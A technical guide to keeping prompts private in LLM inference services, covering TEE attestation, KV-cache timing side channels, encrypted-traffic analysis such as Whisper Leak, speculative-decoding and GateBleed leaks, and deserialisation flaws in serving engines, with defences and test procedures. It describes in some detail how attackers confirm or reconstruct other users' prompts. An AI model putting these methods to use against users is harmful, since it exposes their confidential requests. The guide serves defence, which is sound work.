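Intel and AMD do not promise to stop this kind of attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method works on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, but says such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD also considers them out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Both companies said the same after similar attacks on the older DDR4 memory. Intel says a software update can't change the memory encryption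 of existing processors, so an update won't help.

NVIDIA's material suggests broader protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on PCIe and main memory as a goal of confidential computing. NVIDIA does encrypt PCIe traffic so that the same data looks different each time it is sent, but protecting main memory depends on the CPU makers, who exclude interposer attacks from their threat models.

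A TEE can't protect a customer from an operator that is willing to physically open its own servers. It can still protect against remote intruders, and against employees who have administrator passwords but no access to the building. These are real threats. In its tests, SemiAnalysis found a single provider key that gave access to every server in a cluster.

The arrangement works best when the company that runs the service does not own the machines. A law firm might distrust an AI start-up but trust the large cloud company that rents it servers. Attestation can then keep the start-up from reading the prompts, while the cloud company guards the hardware.

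A key stolen from any genuine Intel server can sign attestation reports for a fake one, so a customer whose verifier accepts every genuine processor is only as safe as the least guarded of them. Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some TEE services have begun to adopt. One is to verify that the hardware is in a trusted data centre, and the other is to accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Both still depend on the people who guard the hardware.

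### Attestation checks to require

The customer's own software should make these checks before it sends a prompt or releases a key, and should stop if any of them fails. A "verified" badge on the provider's website does not replace these checks.

| Requirement | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A valid CPU report that shows current firmware and no debugging access | The operator could use a known flaw or a debugging tool to read the virtual machine |
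| A processor on the customer's approved list, in a data centre the customer trusts | The report could be a forgery signed with a key stolen elsewhere |
| A GPU report with valid, unrevoked certificates and measurements that match NVIDIA's published values | The GPU could be running altered or outdated firmware |
| Full confidential mode on every GPU, and on the switches in a Hopper system with eight GPUs | Part of the model could run without protection |
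| A new random number from the verifier in both reports | The operator could replay an old report |
| A hash of the virtual machine's public key in the CPU report | The operator could substitute its own key and read the prompts |
| A software hash that independent experts can reproduce from published code | The report could vouch for software that copies every prompt to the operator |
| New reports after every restart or update | The operator could change the software after the first check |

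GPUs also have a developer mode, which turns on performance counters and turns off some protections. According to NVIDIA, a GPU in this mode fails attestation even though the flag that marks it as ready for work is already set. The customer should therefore rely on the full attestation report rather than the flag.

A cloud machine labelled "confidential" can still have some protections switched off. Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned software at start-up, was off on the confidential Google Cloud machine that Wang and colleagues used for their tests. They say they were measuring performance and did not assess the setup's security.

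### Threats that remain

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. The vLLM flaw that gave Bob a reply meant for Alice would still occur inside a TEE, because the flaw is in the engine the TEE protects. An intruder who breaks into the engine can also read prompts after the virtual machine has decrypted them. Operators should keep the software inside the TEE small, patch it quickly, and leave out remote login and prompt logging.

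The CPU's protection has software flaws too. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies that describe weaknesses in SEV-SNP or TDX, many of which an attacker could exploit without touching the hardware. Customers should set a minimum firmware version and raise it after each security update.

The host can also learn something from the traffic it carries. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the surrounding labels and counters readable. The host can use these to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. It can also get some idea of the size of large transfers from how long they take. The researchers did not recover any prompts or weights this way, but they could not fully examine the path this data takes because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed source.

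A TEE does not hide the length and timing of replies from someone watching the network, or stop users of the same engine from detecting one another's cached prompts. If several customers share a confidential GPU through MIG, leaks between instances are also a risk.

A TEE also doesn't stop the operator from cutting the power or the network, so a customer who can't tolerate an outage needs a second provider, with its own set of approved hashes and processors.

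## Deciding which tenants may share cached computation

Prefix caching can let one user of a serving engine detect another's prompts even when the server's memory is encrypted, because the leak results from normal caching behavior. The operator therefore has to decide which users may reuse one another's KV cache.

### How reply times reveal a shared prefix

vLLM gives each full block of 16 tokens a hash, computed from the block's own tokens and the hash of the block before it. The tenth block's hash therefore depends on all 160 tokens up to that point. When a request arrives, the engine looks up its blocks in order until it reaches one that is not in the cache. It reuses everything before that block and computes the rest.

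A prompt of 2,119 tokens fills 132 blocks. If two such prompts first differ around token 1,990, the second can reuse 124 blocks, but it can reuse none if they differ at token 5. SGLang instead stores prefixes in a radix tree, where prompts share a path until they diverge, so it can match prefixes token by token. By default, neither engine checks who sent the text.

Reusing cached computation shortens the time to first token (TTFT). Addagada measured a drop from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds with a seven-billion-parameter model on an A100, or about 0.9 milliseconds per block. On a laptop with a different engine, caching 781 tokens cut TTFT from 1,861 to 173 milliseconds. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the gap between cached and uncached requests grows with prefix length and model size, and shrinks on faster GPUs.

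### Reconstructing, choosing and confirming

An attacker may want to reconstruct an unknown prompt, pick the right one from a list of candidates, or confirm a single value, and these goals vary greatly in difficulty.

Suppose an attacker wants to reconstruct free text from a cache with 16-token blocks. A partly correct block gives no signal, so the attacker has to guess all 16 tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are 152,000^16, or about 10^83, possible blocks. A language model can rule out most of them, but even ten plausible choices per token would leave 10^16.

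Many business prompts are templates that software fills in. A bank's software might use "Show transactions for account N", and an attacker who uses the same software can learn the template. If the attacker knows every other token in the block, an eight-digit account number has only 10^8 possibilities. At ten guesses per second, trying them all would take about 116 days, far longer than most cache entries last. If the first four digits identify the branch and the attacker knows them, only 10,000 possibilities remain, and trying them all would take about 17 minutes.

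An attacker can test each candidate value with a single query. If the attacker asks about account 12345678 and gets a fast reply, somebody recently asked about that account. Even with larger blocks, the attacker can repeat this for a list of customers and learn whom the bank has been looking into, without recovering any other text.

One query is only the theoretical minimum. A single matching block saves about 0.9 milliseconds in Addagada's setup, which noise can easily hide. The time difference is much larger if the template continues after the account number, because a correct guess then lets the engine reuse the later blocks too. With 100 blocks of known text after the number, a correct guess would save about 90 milliseconds. Developers can therefore weaken the signal by putting sensitive fields at the end of the prompt, which also lets more requests share the text before them.

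### Why the published success rates are not comparable

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PromptPeek, an attack that reconstructs another user's prompt one token at a time. It relies on the order of replies, although later papers often call it a timing attack. SGLang can prioritize waiting requests with the longest cached prefix, so when the attacker submits several guesses together, the reply to the correct one comes back early. The attacker generates likely guesses with a language model on their own machine. When the attacker knew the prompt template, PromptPeek recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 requests.

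Early Bird (2024) also works token by token but measures time to first token (TTFT). It needs a cache that matches single tokens, but recent versions of vLLM no longer offer one-token blocks. InputSnatch (2024) fills in the missing fields of a known template. It has a separate method for semantic caches, which reuse whole answers for similar questions.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Reported success |
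|---|---|---|
| PromptPeek | The tokenizer and knowledge of how the server orders requests | 95% with no other knowledge; 98% for an unknown template; 99% for full or partial recovery of the input to a known template |
| Early Bird | A cache that matches single tokens | 89% on average |
| InputSnatch, prefix cache | The template | 62% for diseases; 13.5% for descriptions of symptoms |
| InputSnatch, semantic cache | The general subject | 43–100% across 13 areas of law |

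These figures measure different tasks. Recovering a disease name from a known template is easier than recovering a whole prompt, and PromptPeek's 99% includes partial recoveries. The Early Bird figure comes from a comparison in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Addagada gives 100% for the same attack.

Success also depends on the model under attack. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran two of the attacks on SGLang against models with 14 billion, 8 billion and 1.8 billion parameters. Early Bird, which had to find one token among 467 candidates, succeeded 92.4%, 33.4% and 6.2% of the time, respectively. InputSnatch, which had to find the right pairing of name and medical condition among 250,000 combinations, succeeded 59.4%, 34.2% and 0% of the time.

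An operator should ask what an attacker could learn by sending its own prompts. Free-text chat is fairly safe in a cache with 16-token blocks, but forms and templates are not. Coding assistants and software agents also need care because their prompts often begin with long sections of confidential code or instructions.

### Why a busy server is not a defence

Most attack studies use quiet servers. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) tested a live vLLM server with real users and added background requests. It measured the timing signal with Cohen's d, the difference between the average times for cache hits and misses divided by the spread of those times. Two background workers reduced d from 0.78 to 0.21. With eight workers, d was 0.08, but the further drop was not statistically significant.

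The signal never quite disappeared. In a later experiment, a single comparison of a cached and an uncached request correctly identified the cached one 69.5% of the time with no added load, 52.5% at the load level worst for the attacker and 58.4% with almost constant background requests. A majority vote over nine comparisons would raise these rates to 89.5%, 56.2% and 69.9% if the measurements were independent. Independent measurements are hard to get in practice because a wrong guess enters the cache the first time the attacker sends it.

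Heavy server load is still a poor defence because the operator doesn't control it. Attackers can wait until the server is quiet, and adding artificial load would slow everyone down and waste GPU time. PromptPeek benefits from a queue, since it depends on the order in which the server handles waiting requests. Wu and colleagues found that other users' traffic can push a prompt out of the cache before the attack finishes, but that also depends on how busy the service is.

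Abu Bakar's result matters mainly for testing, because an operator who tests for leaks in the middle of a working day may find nothing and wrongly conclude that the cache is safe. The result has been shown only on vLLM, and two small trials on SGLang were inconclusive.

### A salt for each tenant

The simplest fix is a cache salt, a value the engine includes when it hashes the first block. Each block's hash feeds into the next, so the salt changes every later hash too, and only requests with the same salt can share entries. vLLM added an optional salt in 2025 after a vulnerability report (CVE-2025-46570) described the timing leak.

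In Addagada's KVGov design, the server derives each salt from the tenant's identity and a secret key, which adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. The gateway must set the salt itself from the authenticated account and replace any value the client supplies, because an attacker who could send another tenant's salt could test that tenant's cache. Users with the same salt can still test for one another's prompts.

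Addagada reports that salts reduce the success of all three attacks to zero, but that result comes from a simulation in which a salted cache can't produce a hit across tenants. Yan and Zhang provide better evidence. In their tests, salts stopped Early Bird, InputSnatch and OptiLeak (a newer attack that uses the order of replies) on all three models.

The main drawback of salts is that the server repeats work it has already done for another tenant. Tenants can still reuse computation from their own earlier requests, including long conversations, where each new message repeats the whole history. The amount of extra work therefore depends on the traffic. Chu and colleagues found that reuse between users was 9.5% in one set of conversations, 25.5% in another and 63.1% in a collection of task prompts. An operator can measure this reuse in its own logs before deciding that salts add too much work.

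### A salt after the common preamble

Many services begin every prompt with the same instructions. If every tenant already knows them, a cache hit on them reveals nothing, so the operator can leave them unsalted and add the salt at the first block that may contain private text. All later hashes then differ between tenants.

Addagada gives the example of a prompt with a 2,000-token preamble and 119 private tokens. The preamble fills exactly 125 blocks, and the private tokens take up eight more, the last only partly full.

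- With the whole prompt in the cache, TTFT is 32.8 milliseconds.
- Computing 119 of the 2,119 tokens adds about 119/2,119 of the uncached time of 149.6 milliseconds, or 8.4 milliseconds.
- TTFT is then about 41.2 milliseconds, which saves 108.4 of the 116.8 milliseconds that full sharing would save.

Based on the A100 measurements, the operator would keep an estimated 93% or so of the benefit, though nobody has yet measured the method in a working server. If the preamble is 1,500 tokens and the prompt's total length stays the same, the estimate falls to 63%.

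vLLM's salt applies only from the first block, so an operator would have to modify the engine. The operator also has to put the boundary in the right place. Addagada argues that salting the preamble would take nothing away from an attacker, but that is true only if the preamble is public. If it contains one customer's confidential instructions, other tenants could try to confirm or reconstruct them.

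### Sharing only what seems safe

SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, decides which cache entries tenants may share based on their content. Every new entry starts as private. Simple rules screen for obvious personal data such as email addresses, a small language model checks what they miss, and the main model handles the hardest cases. SafeKV shares an entry with other tenants only after it passes these checks, and makes it private again if the pattern of requests looks like an attack.

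In more than 94% of test periods, the attacker could not reliably tell hits from misses. The remaining risk comes mostly from sensitive text that the checks miss, such as "I pick up insulin weekly", an example from Pennas and colleagues. To detect attacks, SafeKV monitors the ratio of an entry's different users to its hits, but the paper treats a high ratio as suspicious in one section and a low ratio as suspicious in another. Anyone who implements SafeKV will need to test which ratio indicates an attack.

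CacheSolidarity tracks who uses each cache entry, without inspecting the content. It records the user who created the entry, and when a second user reuses a prefix, it flags the point where their prompts diverge. After that, no other user can reuse someone else's cached text beyond the flag. If many customers use one template, they still share the cached template but not the names they fill in.

In tests by Pennas and colleagues, CacheSolidarity protected about 96% of the prompts with private information, and SafeKV about 97%. The team wrote its own version of SafeKV because the original code is not public. CacheSolidarity can't protect a secret in the first block, and it can't stop an attacker whose first guess is correct if nobody else has yet reused the prefix. The second weakness is serious for a bank or hospital, because an attacker who wants to confirm one value needs only one guess.

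CacheSolidarity can also turn itself off when the server is so busy that cache hits and misses look alike. Pennas and colleagues suggest letting it do so more readily where speed matters most, but Abu Bakar's results show that repeated measurements can still tell hits from misses on a busy server. Operators should always keep the protection on, especially since its checks take only 0.007 milliseconds per request.

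### Delaying replies instead

Mirage shares one cache among all users and hides cache hits. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive prefix. The first continuation gets a normal reply. If the same user quickly tries another, Mirage delays the replies until they look like cache misses. It delays every piece of the answer by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens stay natural. It also shuffles the order of replies to block attacks like PromptPeek. The GPU can work on other requests during the delay.

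In tests, this cut the success rates of Early Bird and InputSnatch to 0.4% or less and OptiLeak's to zero. A classifier that examined the full timing of replies still did slightly better than chance.

The free first guess is again a weakness. Mirage counts attempts separately for each authenticated user, so an attacker with 50 accounts would presumably get 50 free guesses. A user also regains the free guess after about two minutes without a new attempt. The operator can remove the free guess, but without it, even an honest user's first request to a sensitive prefix took 417 milliseconds instead of 150.

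| Defence | What can still leak | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache or salt for each tenant | Prompts of users within the same tenant | TTFT 2–39% higher on Llama 2 models (Chu and colleagues); 44–46% higher on a 14-billion-parameter model (Yan and Zhang) |
| Salt after the preamble | The preamble | Not measured; an estimated 7% of the caching benefit in the best example |
| SafeKV | Sensitive text that the checks miss | TTFT 12% above full sharing on Qwen3-235B, against 50% with separate caches; 34% against 118% on DeepSeek-R1 |
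| CacheSolidarity | Secrets in the first block; a correct first guess | Performance within 5–10% of full sharing on average |
| Mirage | A correct first guess; a faint timing signal | TTFT up to 1.5% higher for public prompts; 418 milliseconds instead of about 150 for a prefix under attack |

The overheads come from different models and workloads, so we can't use them to rank the defences precisely. Only the salts remove the signal between tenants without first having to detect a secret or an attack. Pennas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own system and recommend full isolation for anyone who needs absolute security.

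### Semantic caches need separate indexes

A semantic cache turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a new question is close enough to an earlier one, the cache returns the earlier answer without running the model. Adding a salt does not separate tenants here, because the cache matches questions by similar meaning rather than equal hashes, and the salt does not change how similar two questions are.

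These caches are also easier to attack. The attacker doesn't need the exact wording, and a hit saves the time it takes to generate a whole answer, which was 70 to 450 milliseconds in Yan and Zhang's tests. On a set of 40 medical topics, their attacker was right 96–99% of the time about which of ten candidates a victim had asked about. A version of Mirage reduced this to 4–13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But a hit may also give the attacker an answer written for somebody else, and delaying the answer doesn't prevent that.

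Operators should give each tenant a separate index, so that a search can't find another tenant's questions. If a cache requires an exact match of the whole prompt, adding a salt to its key is enough.

### Defaults and provider scopes

Pennas and colleagues summarise who shares cached prefixes at the main providers. The SGLang entry describes the unprotected setup that Chu and colleagues used for comparison.

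| Service or engine | Who can share cached prefixes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in the same organisation |
| Anthropic | Users in the same workspace |
| Azure OpenAI | Users of the same subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users of the same account |
| Google Vertex AI | Users of the same project |
| vLLM | Everyone who uses the server, unless the operator sets salts |
| SGLang | Everyone who uses the server, unless the operator separates them |

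Providers can change these scopes, as Anthropic did recently when it narrowed its own from the organisation to the workspace. Customers should check the current documentation and ask how long cache entries last, since longer lifetimes give an attacker more time. Pennas and colleagues list lifetimes of 5 to 60 minutes for OpenAI and up to 30 days for Google, depending on the customer's settings.

A provider that limits cache sharing to each customer's account protects its direct customers from one another, but not necessarily those customers' own clients. Suppose a start-up sells a contract-review tool to 40 law firms and sends all their requests through one OpenAI organisation. The provider sees one customer, so rival firms may share a cache. The start-up has to separate the firms itself, and should ask the provider which account boundaries also separate the cache.

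### A rule for sharing

People should share a cache only if they would be allowed to know what the others are asking. Each customer organisation therefore needs its own salt, and so does each team or user within it whose work is confidential from colleagues, such as lawyers on opposite sides of an internal information barrier.

If salting reduces cache reuse too much, the operator should first check whether prompts share a long public preamble and consider salting only after it. SafeKV, CacheSolidarity and Mirage suit services where an occasional leak would do little harm. They are a poor choice for medical, legal or financial templates, where an attacker may need to confirm only one name. If an engine can't apply salts, the operator can turn off prefix caching or run a separate copy of the engine for each tenant.

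### A test for hits between tenants

The operator needs two test accounts, A and B, that belong to different tenants. The test should run when the server is quiet and use the largest model available, because both make a leak easier to detect.

1. Generate about 2,000 tokens of random text that nobody has sent before, and send it from account A.
2. Send the same text from account A again. This reply should be much faster. If it isn't, caching is off or the test is too noisy, and the remaining steps would prove nothing.
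3. Send the text once from account B and record the TTFT. Do not repeat it, because B's own request puts the text in B's cache.
4. Send new random text of the same length from account B, to measure a true miss.
5. Repeat the whole sequence about 50 times with new text, changing the order of steps 3 and 4.

B's times for A's text should look like its times for new text. Operators can also check the engine's count of cached tokens, which is more reliable than timing. The test fails if B reuses any tokens from A's text. Addagada used vLLM's counters to confirm that requests meant to be uncached were uncached, and rejected any run in which more than 5% of those requests' tokens came from the cache.

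Two additional tests cover likely mistakes. If clients can supply a salt, B should send A's text with A's salt, and the request should still miss the cache. If the service has a semantic cache, B should send a reworded version of one of A's questions, and should get neither a fast reply nor A's answer.

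## Limiting what the timing and size of replies reveal

Cache salts do not protect against an observer who only watches the network, such as an internet provider, a government or somebody on the same Wi-Fi. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces, each as soon as it is ready, so the gaps between packets show how fast the model is working. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the words of the answer but adds a nearly constant number of bytes to each piece, so a longer piece makes a longer packet.

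### How packet sizes reveal a topic

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from Meta's Llama 2 model running on Cloudflare's inference service. The four-character token "Port" arrived in a 95-byte packet, and the two-character token "ug" in a 93-byte packet. Each packet therefore had 91 bytes of overhead, which an observer can subtract to get the token's length.

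Suppose an assistant with the same overhead answers questions about health and money. For simplicity, each word is one token and includes the space before it.

| Reply | Packet sizes in bytes | Token lengths |
|---|---|---|
| "Chemotherapy often causes nausea" | 103, 97, 98, 98 | 12, 6, 7, 7 |
| "You can file for bankruptcy" | 94, 95, 96, 95, 102 | 3, 4, 5, 4, 11 |

Many sentences have the same token lengths, so a few packets reveal little about the text. But a full reply can have hundreds of tokens, and replies on one topic tend to repeat the same terms. An observer can therefore send the service thousands of questions, record the traffic and train a classifier to recognise a topic.

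In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University used token lengths to reconstruct the text of replies. They recovered 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Cloudflare could reproduce their examples but found that accuracy varied widely on other replies and models.

### Whisper Leak

Grouping several tokens into each packet hides their individual lengths. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer could still identify the topic. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models from major providers. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers to pick out the replies about money laundering. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

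A classifier's precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations on the topic that it flags. The area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the two, exceeded 98% for 17 of the 28 models. Packet sizes were usually more revealing than timing. For Mistral Large, the score was 100% using sizes alone and 64% using timing alone.

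A classifier with a high score can still raise many false alarms, because sensitive topics are rare. Suppose an observer watches a million conversations, of which 100 are about money laundering. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. If the observer watches only a suspect who raises the topic in one conversation out of ten, about 91% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

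McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with one target conversation for every 10,000 others. They report 100% precision for 17 models while detecting up to 20% of the target conversations. At 50% recall, precision stays at 100% for only eight models and falls to 10.5% for four.

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) states that its precision figures are projections, and their sudden drop comes from the small test set. The published figures fit a test on about 2,340 unrelated questions, in which a single false alarm lowers the projected precision from 100% to 10.5%. A classifier with no false alarms in a test of that size could still have a true false-alarm rate of one in 780. At that rate and 20% recall, its precision would be about 1.5%. The study therefore shows that the topic leaks, but not that anyone could monitor a whole population without false alarms.

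The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI's fix adds a field of random text to each piece of the reply, and Microsoft and Mistral do much the same. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* says this padding is on by default but lets developers turn it off to save bandwidth, so operators should check that their software leaves it on.

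On Microsoft's Azure service, padding lowered the attack classifier's score for GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk there, but it is judging its own product, and a classifier with that score could still be useful against somebody already under suspicion.

### Other attacks on encrypted replies

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) compared seven ways of deploying a model. Only one, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI and Google run themselves, had full protection, with tokens batched and packets padded. In the other six, a classifier picked the correct medical or legal topic from ten options 73% to 98% of the time.

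Padding added by the model's provider may not protect people who use the model through another company's app. The app's server unpacks the reply and often streams it to the user one token at a time, without padding. In the medical test, the classifier was right 73% of the time on traffic from GPT-4o's own interface and 92% of the time on traffic from a chatbot built on GPT-4o.

NetEcho also tries to recover whole conversations by having language models write text that fits the observed traffic. It recovered about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. However, the attacker had first recorded thousands of exchanges with the same application, and the prompts followed a fixed structure. The result therefore applies better to a symptom checker than to open-ended chat. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) concludes that padding and batching largely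 defeat current methods of reconstructing dialogue. NetEcho's result does not contradict this, because the NetEcho study did not attack the fully protected chatbots.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models for the largest of these studies, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. From the traffic, they identified the model 97.7% of the time. Using only the reply, they identified which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as coding or summarising, with 67.4% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing. They also identified which of ten tasks a team of AI agents was doing with about 85% accuracy, or 66.5% to 78% when they could see only one agent's traffic.

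As in most of the GPU attacks, the classifier chose from a list that contained the right answer, but the study still suggests that hiding packet sizes alone is not enough to conceal which model is running. Removing all the packet-size measurements did not make the model any harder to identify, because bursts of packets carried much of the same information.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a model by having a small draft model, or a search through stored text, propose several tokens that the main model then checks in one pass. The main model accepts the tokens up to the first mistake and supplies the next one itself. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains that the number of accepted tokens depends on how predictable the text is.

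Suppose the draft always proposes four tokens. In a stock phrase such as "consult your doctor or pharmacist", all four may be right, and the server sends five tokens at once. At the name of a rare drug, the first guess may be wrong, and the server sends only one. The sequence of large and small packets therefore depends on the content of the answer.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this pattern to identify questions to a medical chatbot.

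| What the attacker knew | Correct identifications | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The exact 50 questions, with three research methods of speculative decoding | 92–100% | 2% |
| The exact 50 questions, with the EAGLE method on a remote vLLM server | 78% | 2% |
| The same questions in different words | Up to 19–40%, depending on the method | 2% |
| Only a list of common diseases | 23–36% for a disease with similar symptoms | 6% |

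The first two rows show results at a low temperature, a setting that makes answers more predictable. At a temperature of 1.0, accuracy on the vLLM server fell to 24%. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) gives the attack's accuracy on production vLLM systems as more than 90%, but the figures above 90% come from the research methods.

On the vLLM server, an attacker using packet timing alone could identify only 14.4% of the questions, and 6.4% under simulated heavy load. Load doesn't change packet sizes, so a busy server gives no protection against an attacker who uses them. Making all tokens the same length doesn't solve the problem either, because a packet with five tokens is still larger than a packet with one.

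When the draft comes from stored text, a malicious user can also extract that text by noting which tokens arrive together. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. Operators should therefore draft only from public text.

### GateBleed

GateBleed exploits timing inside the server. Recent Intel server processors have a matrix unit called AMX in each core, which can run AI models without a GPU. When AMX is idle, the processor cuts its power in stages (power gating), and the next AMX operation has to wait for the unit to power back up. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues measured a delay of about 50 processor cycles when AMX was fully on and up to 20,000 when it was fully off.

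The attacker needs to run an ordinary program on the same CPU core as the model. The attacker sends the model a query and then times its own AMX operation. A quick result means the model has just used AMX, and a slow one means the model stopped earlier. Padding the model's running time does not prevent this attack, because the attacker isn't timing the model.

The researchers used this to infer three things:

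- **The expert that handled the query.** Some models send each input to one of several sub-networks, called experts. The attack always identified the right one when the two experts differed by at least eight layers, but it did no better than guessing when they differed by two.
- **Whether the model stopped early.** Some models skip their remaining layers once they are confident. The attack detected this with 99.7% accuracy in a small image model.
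- **Whether the query was in the training data.** Accuracy was 81% for a language model and 99% for the image model.

The last result could show that a company trained its model on somebody's medical scan. But the language model was trained on only 784 sentences, and the team deliberately gave its experts different depths. The attacker also sent all the queries, so these tests did not expose another user's prompts. A separate remote version of the attack can read a server's memory, but only if the server's software also has a Spectre flaw, an older kind of processor vulnerability.

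Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that weakens the remote attack but does not affect the local ones. Keeping AMX always on closes the leak and uses 2% to 12% more power, while keeping it off between operations adds 35% to the running time. Resetting AMX whenever the core switches programs stops the attacks on models and uses 2% to 9% more power at typical switching rates. Operators who run inference on CPUs can avoid the local attacks by never letting two tenants share a core.

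### Comparing the defences

The table combines results from Wei and colleagues and from McDonald and Bar Or. "Accuracy" refers to the medical questions, and "score" refers to the money-laundering test on GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | What still leaks | Bandwidth | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Accuracy near 2% for two methods of speculative decoding and 27–34% for a third; score of 92.9%, down from 97.5% | Text 5–8 times larger | Almost none |
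| Padding every packet to the same size | Accuracy of 2%, the same as guessing; the number and timing of packets remain visible | Text 230 times larger | Almost none |
| Token batching | Accuracy of 9–52% when the server combines 20 decoding steps, down from 49–100%; score of 94.8% with five tokens per packet, down from 98.2% | Lower | The time to fill a batch |
| Random dummy packets | Score of 93.3%, down from 98.1% | 2–3 times higher | Almost none |
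| Random delay | All packet sizes; not measured | Unchanged | The length of the delay |
| Equal packets at fixed intervals | When the answer starts and how long it lasts; not measured | Depends on packet size and interval | Usually up to one interval |
| No streaming | Total size and time | Lower | The user waits for the whole answer |

Random delay is the weakest defense because it leaves packet sizes unchanged. Random padding adds little overhead and is a sensible minimum, preferably combined with sending at least five tokens per packet.

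With Cloudflare's 91 bytes of overhead per packet, padding each token to 1,024 bytes would multiply total traffic by about 12. The figure of 230 times is higher because it leaves out this overhead. A padded 500-token answer would take about 560 KB.

Sending equal-sized packets at fixed intervals can use even less data. At 50 tokens per second, the same answer takes ten seconds, and sending it token by token uses about 48 KB. Sending one packet with 256 bytes of padded text every tenth of a second uses about 35 KB, because the server sends 100 packets instead of 500. The server has to send a dummy packet when it has no new text and hold back any text that doesn't fit. To hide the length of the answer, it should also keep sending dummy packets until the next multiple of, say, ten seconds. These estimates suggest that this protection is practical for medical and legal services. The wait for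 the first packet can still reveal a shared prefix, so cache salts are needed to prevent that leak.

The protection has to cover the last connection to the user. A company that builds on another provider's model should therefore pad its own stream or send it through a gateway that pads it.

### A packet-capture test

An operator can run this test with a test account and invented questions. Its cost is mostly the price of the model's replies.

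1. Write 100 versions of a question on one sensitive topic and collect several thousand unrelated questions of similar length.
2. Start a packet-capture tool such as tcpdump on the user's side of the connection, so that it records what an outside observer would see.
3. Send each sensitive version many times and each unrelated question once, in random order. Add random extra spaces to make every prompt unique, because cached prompts would distort the timing.
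4. Extract the sizes of the encrypted TLS records in each reply and the gaps between them.
5. Train a classifier on 80% of the sensitive versions and 80% of the unrelated questions, and test it on the rest. All copies of one version must stay on the same side of the split. McDonald and Bar Or have published code for this.
6. Repeat the training with the topic labels shuffled, which shows how well the classifier does by chance.
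7. Run the whole test with the defences off and then on.

The classifier should clearly beat the shuffled labels when the defences are off. If it doesn't, the test is too weak to show that the defences work. Once they are on, the classifier should do no better than chance. If it still beats chance, the operator can train it on sizes alone and on timing alone to find out which one leaks.

An operator needs to run about 30,000 unrelated test questions without a false alarm to claim a false-alarm rate below one in 10,000. The test should use the live settings for batching and speculative decoding, and the operator should repeat it whenever the engine, the gateway or the app that streams the reply changes.

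## Securing serving engines and gateways

Cache salts and padded replies protect tenants only while the serving engine works as intended. An attacker who can run code inside the engine does not need timing attacks, because the engine holds every tenant's prompts, answers and KV cache in readable form, along with the model weights.

Engines are also easy to attack. They accept text, images, video and web links from untrusted users and pass them to complex decoding software. The processes that run a large model often accept messages from one another without checking who sent them.

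NEAR AI (2026), a company that sells private inference, reported a breach of this kind. On 8 November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of NEAR AI's servers. SGLang was running inside a TEE, so the attacker's code ran there too and could have read any request the server processed that day, including those sent in confidential mode. The attacker then moved to other systems, downloaded the account details of about 100 users and took chat histories from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys.

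NEAR AI fixed its own servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. By 10 November, NEAR AI had not named the affected versions or said whether SGLang had released a fix, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). Other operators therefore could not tell whether their servers were safe.

### What causes the flaws

The most persistent cause is unsafe deserialisation. Deserialisation turns the bytes a program receives back into data. Python's pickle format can carry instructions as well as data, and Python runs them while loading the message. A server that unpickles a stranger's message therefore runs any code the stranger put in it.

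In 2024, Oligo Security, which sells software that detects such attacks, found that Meta's Llama Stack did this with messages from ZeroMQ, a library that connects processes over a network. Anyone who could reach the port could send a message. Oligo then found almost the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied files from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo calls the pattern ShadowMQ.

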